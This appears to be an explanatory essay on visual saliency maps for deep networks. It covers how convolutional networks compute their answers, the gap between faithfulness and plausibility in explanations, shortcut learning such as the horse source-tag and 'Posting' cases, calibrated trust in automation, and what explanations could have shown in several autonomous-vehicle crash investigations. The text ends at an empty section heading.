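# Visual saliency explanations for deep networks: why black-box models are asked to justify their decisions to people

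## What makes a deep network a black box, and what a saliency map shows

A saliency map, or heat map, is a picture that shows how much each pixel or region of an input contributed to a model's output. It is usually laid over the input image in transparent colour, which is strongest where the image influenced the output most. Researchers compute these maps mainly for deep neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an answer through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers ("weights") adjusted by training on example data. Deep networks label photographs, help doctors diagnose disease and help steer cars, but they do not give reasons for their answers.

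The demand for saliency maps comes from people who have to answer for what a network recommends. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, a survey for newcomers, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022) ask how someone accountable for a decision can trust a network's recommendation and justify using it. Their example is a hospital system that predicts whether a patient has a terminal illness, where both doctor and patient need a rationale they can understand. Saliency maps became a standard response to that need. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call them a cornerstone of visual explanation but add that researchers still do not agree on what they are for.

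### From a photograph to an answer

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) presented early work on saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They used a convolutional network, a deep network that applies small learned filters across an image, layer after layer, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

The photograph enters the network as three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over these numbers. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose, ignoring colour, that a filter is three pixels wide and three high, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over an evenly lit patch, the sum is 0. Where dark fur of brightness 10 on the left meets bright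 sky of brightness 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges between dark and bright areas, and the grid of its responses across the whole image is called a feature map. In a real network, training sets the weights, and many of the resulting filters match no pattern that has a name.

Ras and colleagues describe two further operations. The rectified linear function (ReLU) replaces every negative response with zero, so an edge from bright to dark, which would give −570 under the filter above, gives zero after ReLU. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the feature map and discards some detail about position. The next layer's filters slide over these feature maps instead of over pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later filters can respond to combinations of those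 combinations.

The 2013 network has 64 filters in its first layer and 256 in each of the next four. After them come two layers in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before: one of 4,096 units, then one of 1,000, a unit for each class. The number that comes out of a class's unit is its class score. A last formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), summed over all classes k.

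If there were only three classes, and "dog" scored 5, "wolf" 3 and "cat" 1, the probabilities would round to 87, 12 and 2 per cent. The answer is the class with the highest score. Saliency maps often start from the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the score of "wolf" falls.

This network's top answer was wrong for 39.7 per cent of photographs outside its training set, and its top five answers were all wrong for 17.7 per cent, which was a good result in 2013.

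### Why printing the weights does not help

Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every step of its computation. The last layer alone, which connects 4,096 units to 1,000 output units, has 4,096,000 weights. The weight from unit 2,117 to "Siberian husky", for example, might be 0.03. But the output of unit 2,117 is itself a weighted sum of many numbers from the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. All these numbers together determine the answer, but a person can't find the reason for it in any one of them.

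A deep network is hard to interpret partly because of its size and partly because a weight's effect on the output depends on the image. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a simpler case, a linear model, which has one weight per pixel for each class and adds up the products of weights and pixel values. The size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel, and that importance is the same for every photograph. This doesn't hold in a deep network because of ReLU and max-pooling. A filter's response may be positive in one photograph and count towards the score. If it is negative in the next photograph, ReLU sets it to zero, and every weight that multiplies it contributes nothing.

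People call a deep network a black box because they cannot tell why it produced a particular output, even when they can see its inputs, outputs and weights.

"Black box" can also refer to secrecy, which is a different problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to understand and for functions that a company owns and keeps secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. If the program were published, judges could read the list of inputs and see what was missing. Publishing the 8,192 pages would not help users of the image network in the same way,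 because the network would still be too complicated to understand.

Rudin proposes avoiding opaque models in high-stakes decisions altogether. She reports that a list of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she holds that designers can build some forms of it into a vision model without losing accuracy. Most people who use image networks have instead kept the opaque model and looked for post-hoc explanations, usually saliency maps. A post-hoc explanation is computed for an already trained model without changing it.

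### What lights up on the dog

The network labels the photograph "dog", a post-hoc method scores each pixel for its influence on the "dog" score, and the resulting map highlights the ears. If the method has worked, a viewer may conclude that small changes to the ears would change the score more than equally small changes to the tail or the lawn.

A saliency map shows which pixels most influence a network's score, and little else follows from it. If the map highlights a dog's ear, the network need not contain anything that corresponds to the idea of an ear. The tail may also have counted, but less. Simonyan and colleagues warn that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, and they had to add a separate colour-based step to recover the whole object's outline. Their maps also record how strongly a pixel influences the score but not in which direction, so making a highlighted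 pixel brighter might have made "dog" less likely.

Many saliency maps are also coarse, because methods often build them from late feature maps that pooling or similar steps have shrunk. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes a sign-recognition network with a late feature map of 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. A saliency map built from it can show which part of the image matters but cannot separate one finger from the next.

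The largest omission from a saliency map is what the network did with the highlighted region. Rudin prints two maps of one photograph of a husky, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. Readers usually see only the map for the correct label, and they would take the husky map for a good explanation of the answer "husky", even though it would explain "flute" equally well. The example supports Rudin's view that the habit of showing only that map is misleading.

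Part of the difficulty is that people's questions can be ambiguous. "Why dog?" may mean "what in this picture suggests a dog?" or "why a dog and not a wolf?" Pointing to the ears might answer the first question but not the second, since wolves have similar ears. Elisha and colleagues argue that existing tests of saliency maps mostly neglect both such contrasts and how specific a category the questioner has in mind.

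### Two meanings of "saliency"

The word "saliency" was used earlier in the study of vision. Koch and Ullman (1985), in *Shifts in selective visual attention*, proposed how simple networks of neuron-like elements could shift attention across a scene. Separate maps register colour, orientation, direction of movement and other features in parallel. A "winner-take-all" network selects the most conspicuous location, and inhibiting that location shifts attention to the next most conspicuous one.

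In *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, Itti and Koch (2001) credit this model with the saliency map, a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous each place in a scene is. Conspicuousness depends on contrast with the surroundings, so in their example a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos attracts attention regardless of what the viewer is trying to do. Their models also have "feature maps", but these register basic properties such as colour, brightness and orientation, and are unrelated to the filters that a network learns from labelled photographs.

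Simonyan and colleagues use "saliency" to mean a pixel's influence on one class score of one network, regardless of where people would look. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn beside a red ball, the older kind of saliency map would probably peak at the ball, because red stands out against green. A map for the class "dog" should stay on the dog if the dog drives the score, and it would change with another class or another network, even for the same photograph.

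A convolutional network applies its filters to every part of an image, and a saliency map is calculated afterwards to show which parts affected the result. It is easy to confuse this with looking, and even Rudin, one of the maps' most severe critics, writes that they show "where the network is looking". People who take that literally are likely to assume that the network noticed what a person would have noticed in the bright patch.

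### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes what produced an output, while a justification gives a reason to accept the output as right. If a network labels a photograph "wolf" because snow fills the background, pointing to the snow correctly explains the label but doesn't justify it, because snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Conversely, the shape of the muzzle may be an excellent reason to say "wolf" even if it had no effect on the score, in which case it justifies the label without explaining it.

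*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a work on models that give their reasons in sentences, quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes accurately describing how a model reached its decision from giving correct arguments for the task. Whether those arguments are correct does not depend on the model. Everyday explanations mix the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the uses people make of explanations, along with teaching and assigning blame.

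So a map justifies a decision to the doctor in the hospital example only if the doctor also accepts that what the network used is a good guide to the right answer. Anyone can see that ears are a good guide to recognizing a dog, but judging a grey patch on a scan takes medical knowledge that the map does not contain.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That argument also assumes that the map correctly shows what the network used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model used to reach its output, from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. The paper is about language systems, but its terms apply equally to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines faithfulness concretely for images as marking all the regions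 that substantially influence the output, and no others.

A saliency map that highlights the dog's ears is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the lawn. A map that spreads over the lawn would then be faithful, even though it would look like a failure of the method.

Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which an unfaithful explanation helps its users. A system answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing in the computation. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

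An explanation can also match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model, offered as an explanation of the first, could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. A judge would then be told that the first model made its prediction because the defendant is black, which would be false.

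People can't tell whether a saliency map shows what the network used just by looking at it. A viewer knows where the dog is in an image but not what the network used, so they end up checking the map against the dog. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-provided answers, because a method has to explain a network's mistakes as well as its successes, and the right map for a mistake may well be one that no expert would have drawn. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats Lipton's warning that developers can end up optimising post-hoc explanations to please people, which may hide a flawed decision process.

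No explanation of a black box can be completely faithful to the model, and critics disagree about what follows from this. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so every explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere, and that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which tenth, none can be trusted. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation loses information and must fail on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use, instead of asking whether the method is faithful. Their position is more practical, but only for someone who can measure the degree of faithfulness, and in 2020 they left designing such a measure to the field as an open challenge.

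## Why test accuracy alone does not earn trust

Counting how often a network is right is a simpler way to judge it than asking how faithful its explanations are. Developers keep some examples with known answers out of training, then run the finished model on them. The share it gets right is its test accuracy. If a classifier labels 94% of unseen examples correctly, its users may reasonably wonder what an explanation could add.

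The unseen examples used to test a model usually come from the same collection as its training examples. Test accuracy therefore shows how well the model does on similar data, and a model can do well on similar data by relying on patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

### How a shortcut arises

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorts messages from an archive of internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with a test accuracy of 94 per cent. The classifier is a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model than a deep network, and its input is the set of words in a message. The words that counted most towards individual predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" occurs in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of the messages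 containing it belong to the atheism group.

In every 1,000 training messages, about 220 contain "Posting", and about 218 of those are labeled "Atheism". Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers depart from the labels. A weight that ties "Posting" to "Atheism" lowers the loss on 218 messages and raises it on 2, so training strengthens that weight. What people wrote about God would also help to separate the groups, but that evidence is spread over many words, most of which probably occur in both groups. Once the model uses "Posting" to label those 218 messages correctly, little error remains on them for it to correct using other words.

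The word "Posting" is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection with it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for the decision rule instead of the feature, meaning a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as the real world.

Nothing in the usual training procedure discourages such rules. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of the problem, writes the procedure as

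θ̂ = arg min over θ of the average of L(f_θ(x), y), taken over the training data.

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's output on input x, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The formula selects the weights with the lowest average loss, regardless of which part of x the model uses to lower it. By this criterion, relying on a message's header is as good as relying on its theological argument if both give the same loss.

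A test set from the same archive has the same flaw. About 220 of 1,000 held-out messages will also contain "Posting", and nearly all of those will be in the atheism group, so the shortcut still works and raises the test accuracy. Cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly split the collection and average the results, doesn't help because every split contains the headers. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a starker case in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the answer the model had to predict, in both the training and validation data.

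Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. More tests with the face in view would have added to his correct answers without revealing how he reached them.

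### When the data change

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to estimate how well their classifier would work outside the archive. They also trained a second classifier after removing by hand many of the words they did not expect to be useful elsewhere.

| Classifier | Test accuracy on archived messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
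| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier got about 939 of the 1,638 web pages right and the cleaned one about 1,130, while guessing would get half right. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. The headers probably don't account for the whole fall in accuracy, because the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points. Either some shortcuts survived the cleaning or web pages differ from discussion messages in other ways.

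People with no training in machine learning were a better guide to which classifier would do better on the web pages than the test score was. Ribeiro and colleagues showed them a few messages with the words that influenced each classifier highlighted, and most picked the right one. The case was fairly easy because anyone can see that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion.

The researchers also produced the problem on purpose by adding ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10 per cent of the reviews in one class and 20 per cent in the other. In the final test data, it appeared in 10 per cent of both. They then trained pairs of models until the two had validation accuracies within 0.1 per cent of each other but final test accuracies at least 5 per cent apart. Nobody could have known from the validation accuracies which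 of the two to use.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) took a network that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on validation pictures from the same search engine but was only 82 per cent accurate on the test pictures. Grad-CAM, the heat-map method the paper introduces, highlighted faces and hair. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women.

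With those proportions, gender is an effective shortcut. A rule that labels every man a doctor and every woman a nurse gets 78 per cent of the doctors and 93 per cent of the nurses right, or 85.5 per cent overall, without using visual evidence such as coats or stethoscopes. If half the people in each profession were women, the same rule would be right half the time.

Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures while keeping the number per class the same. The retrained network scored 90 per cent on what they call a more balanced test set, and its maps highlighted the white coat and stethoscope on a doctor and the short sleeves on a nurse. They do not make clear whether the 82 and 90 per cent scores come from the same test pictures, so retraining may not explain the whole gain. Clothes are a better cue than hair but still an imperfect one, and the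 network might still misclassify a doctor in short sleeves. Even so, the first network's map suggested which pictures to add, whereas its 82 per cent score showed only that something was wrong.

### A source tag on the horses

Sometimes nobody has a second collection, and the fault stays hidden for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used as a standard benchmark. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of light and dark across a picture and adds up weighted evidence from them.

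The deep network and the Fisher vector classifier scored almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.60 for the deep network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier. But heat maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag (a copyright notice from the photographs' origin). People rarely look through thousands of benchmark pictures one by one, and no one had noticed the tag.

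Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". This is better evidence than a heat map because it shows directly that the tag changed the answer. The classifier also recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

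The deep network's output hardly changed when the tag disappeared, but the network had its own shortcut for aeroplanes. It needed square inputs, so the developers had filled out each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips of sky. The network used these strips as part of how it recognised aeroplanes, and filling the border differently strongly affected its output.

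People can miss a shortcut even when a heat map shows it correctly. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this one, and found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns.

### Models trained without labels

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the benchmark, which was small and not very varied. A larger and more varied dataset might therefore help. Many recent models learn from very large collections of pictures without class labels, where a tag on a few hundred horse pictures should matter less. These models turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures, and developers then train small classifiers on those lists.

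*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports shortcuts in unsupervised models as well, including CLIP, which learns by matching pictures from the internet with the text that accompanies them. A classifier built on CLIP told eight kinds of truck apart with 85.0 per cent accuracy, while a network of the same design trained on labels reached 83.8 per cent. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, the CLIP classifier fell to 80.5 per cent, below the other network, which fell only to 83.2 per cent. CLIP had treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a written logo in the corner.

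Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this more to how the model learns than to the data. Writing in a picture often helps to match it with its text, so CLIP's training rewards sensitivity to writing. Other models learn by matching two crops of one photograph, and when the photograph shows a person holding a fish, the person is often enough to make the match. All the models trained without labels that they examined responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. More data of the same kind would probably not fix this, but removing the feature maps in CLIP that responded most to text brought its accuracy with logos back to 85.0 per cent.

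Their most surprising example is a program that finds manufacturing defects. It compares a photograph of a product, pixel by pixel, with photographs of sound products and reports a defect if the difference is large. At first it missed 4 per cent of the defects, but it missed 26 per cent after the researchers switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, which smooths the result. The program had been counting fine-grained noise as part of the difference. Smoothing removed that noise, so the measured difference for defective products also fell, often below the level that triggers a report.

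This program is far simpler than a deep network, but a detector built on a deep network also did worse after the change. Kauffmann and colleagues present their finding as the first of its kind for learning without labels. That claim is too strong for defect detection and similar tasks, because *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it examined sometimes relied on the wrong features. The later work also shows how far one fault can spread. Developers build many products on a model like CLIP, including classifiers for medical scans, and each product may inherit the shortcut.

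### What it means to trust a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model from trusting a prediction. A factory manager considering buying the defect detector has to decide whether it will behave sensibly on the factory's own products, while a worker on the line has to decide whether to throw away a particular bottle. Test accuracy is meant to help with the manager's decision, but shortcuts make it unreliable even for that. It helps the worker very little, because an accuracy of 90 per cent does not show whether the detector is right about this bottle.

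The worker also needs only one explanation, for the bottle at hand, while the manager needs explanations for a selection of examples. Ribeiro and colleagues propose choosing examples that together cover as many influential features as possible without repetition. A few random examples may not be enough. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, so someone who checked five of them at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no tag.

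More trust is also not always better. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on. People can rely on automation too much. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also rely on automation too little, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

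Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and one of their measures of this is calibration. A user who expects a 90 per cent accurate model to be right 90 per cent of the time is well calibrated, but still doesn't know which answers to reject. Knowing that requires what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust rises and falls with the system's capability. For a model that answers one case after another, appropriate trust means relying on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accepting its wrong answers is called over-reliance.

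Appropriate trust is one of three purposes that Selvaraju and colleagues give for explanations. When an AI system is clearly weaker than people, they argue, explanations should help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good as people and reliable enough to use, explanations should give users appropriate trust in it. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, explanations should teach people to make better decisions. This scheme is useful, but it assumes that someone knows how good the system is. The original religion classifier looked ready for users when tested on archived messages, but on web pages it was still weak enough that researchers should have been looking for its failures.

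### An example with 100 cases

An explanation may or may not improve a user's decisions. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its user, deciding alone, is right in 80. If the user accepts every answer the model gives, they get 90 cases right.

Now suppose the user sees an explanation with each answer and, as a result, rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones. They accept 89 answers, of which 85 are right. They decide the remaining 11 cases alone and get 80 per cent right, which is 8.8 on average. Together, the user and the model get 93.8 cases right on average, more than either would alone.

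A user might instead reject 11 answers at random, which is as many as before but no longer aimed at the wrong ones. Then 90 per cent of the 89 accepted answers, or 80.1, are right. Adding the same 8.8 gives 88.9, which is worse than accepting everything.

More generally, if the user rejects w wrong answers and r right ones, the number of correct decisions is

90 − r + 0.8 × (w + r) = 90 + 0.8w − 0.2r.

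Each wrong answer the user rejects adds 0.8 correct decisions on average, and each right answer they reject loses 0.2. The user gains only if more than one in five of the rejected answers is wrong. One in ten of all the answers is wrong, so the explanations must help the user pick out answers that are wrong more than twice as often as that. If the user is less accurate than the model, an explanation that doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones can't improve the result by making them more cautious.

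Convincing heat maps can lead a user to make worse decisions by making them trust the model more. Suppose that without explanations the user would reject 3 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, for a total of 91.4. If every answer comes with a convincing heat map and the user stops rejecting any, the total falls to 90.

The favourable result of 93.8 also depends on the user being as good at the rejected cases as at the others. That may be optimistic, because a picture too blurred for the model may be too blurred for a person. If the user gets only half of the 11 cases right, the total falls to 90.5, which removes almost all of the gain. The user also needs time to decide those cases, which an inspector at a desk may have but a person in a moving car usually doesn't.

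## Errors in autonomous driving and who could use an explanation

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had equipped to drive itself, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over when necessary. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's records.

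People often cite fatal errors like this one as a reason to explain what driving networks do. This assumes that an explanation would have helped someone, so the argument depends on who that person is and what they needed to know.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The SUV located objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predicted its path. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

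| Seconds before impact | Speed of SUV (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
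| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions, leaving only a single position, which shows neither speed nor direction. This happened repeatedly as the woman walked across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not included crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians.

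The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it already required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because it worried that false alarms could cause violent braking. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no alert. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gradually, 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

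By a rough calculation, gentle braking would have stopped the SUV in time if it had begun when the radar first detected the woman. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d. At first detection, the SUV was about 107 metres away and travelling at 19.8 metres per second, so it needed a deceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 22 metres away and needed roughly 8.5. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at about 9 on that road, but brakes need a moment to take effect, so even an immediate emergency stop might only have reduced the force of the impact.

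The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

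The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the vehicle's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events. Records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip and that she had not touched the tablet near the time of the crash. A camera facing her showed she looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The previous autumn, Uber had reduced the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one.

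If Uber had computed saliency maps for the classes "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", they might have shown which parts of the woman and her bicycle made the classification keep changing. Maps of the camera images would have covered only part of the evidence, because the recorded classes came from radar and lidar, and the woman became visible on the forward camera only about two seconds before impact. No map would have shown that the software discarded her past positions or delayed braking for a second. People had written those rules, and investigators could learn about them by asking Uber.

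### Williston and the missing picture

Investigators learned much less about the software in an earlier crash, on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S drove under the side of a semitrailer that was turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. The NTSB found that he had set the speed to 74 mph just under two minutes before the crash and had not braked or steered since. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time.

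Tesla gave investigators data on 53 variables, but the data contained no record that the car had detected the truck. Autopilot did not slow down, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, although both were switched on. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, also found that the emergency braking system gave no warning.

It is hard to tell why something is missing from a log. The network that processed the camera images may have given the trailer a low score, or another part of the software may have dismissed it. A saliency map might have helped tell these possibilities apart by showing whether the side of the trailer affected the network's output. But computing one would have required the image the network received, and the images investigators recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier event.

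Tesla had more data to give investigators after a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the company supplied video from the forward camera and images from other cameras, and investigators used the video to estimate that the truck was moving at 11 mph. With those images and the version of the network running in the car, Tesla could in principle also have computed a saliency map.

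### Crashes whose cause is still in dispute

A Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a freeway on foot in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, reports that, according to the driver, the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode, which still requires the driver to stay in control. Police reviewed the dash-cam video and concluded that the car was travelling at 70 mph and braked and steered left before the impact. It is unclear from their description whether the driver or the software braked.

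A saliency map may correctly show what influenced the network's output and still fail to explain what the car did, because a driver can override the system. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had done so in another fatal crash, which NHTSA was also investigating (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

For two crashes from October 2025, there is better evidence that driver assistance was on but less about what it was doing. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that one Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida and another in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to the federal regulator, which list driver assistance as verified to be engaged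 and the speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and the entry on the system's operating area, claiming they were confidential business information.

The blacked-out descriptions might have explained why the cars stopped. In the Williston car's software, Autopilot would stop the car in its lane if the driver ignored a series of warnings to hold the wheel. Nobody has shown that this happened in Florida or Arizona, and both of those cars were newer than the Williston car. But if it did, a saliency map would direct attention to the road even though the car stopped because of a rule about the driver.

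Barmann also reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving in October 2025, with 58 reports of cars going through red lights, entering oncoming traffic or making similar errors. That month, the regulator also opened an inquiry into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled its software in December. In January 2026, the NTSB began its own investigation after similar incidents in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA opened another inquiry after a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked SUV and that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

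### Crashes and crash rates

These cases don't show how often automated vehicles crash. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Calculating a crash rate from that list would also require the number of miles driven.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, although they used crashes that the company must report to the regulator.

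The comparison covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's taxis kill fewer people. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so at that rate one would expect only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The comparison also doesn't apply to Tesla's systems, which rely on a human driver to correct their mistakes.

### A driver with seconds to act

The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before impact. That was too late for a heat map on her tablet to help, and studying one earlier would also have kept her from watching the road. She could have avoided the crash or made it less severe without understanding the software. When police repeated the drive under the same lighting, the officer at the wheel could see a pedestrian in dark clothing from 637 feet away.

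An earlier warning would have been more useful to the Uber operator than an explanation. In Volvo's simulation, the car's factory system would have sounded a collision warning 2.5 seconds before impact, more than two seconds earlier than Uber's alert. But warnings can also fail. The driver in Williston received seven visual warnings to hold the wheel, six of them followed by a chime, and still left the driving to Autopilot.

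### An engineer looking for faults

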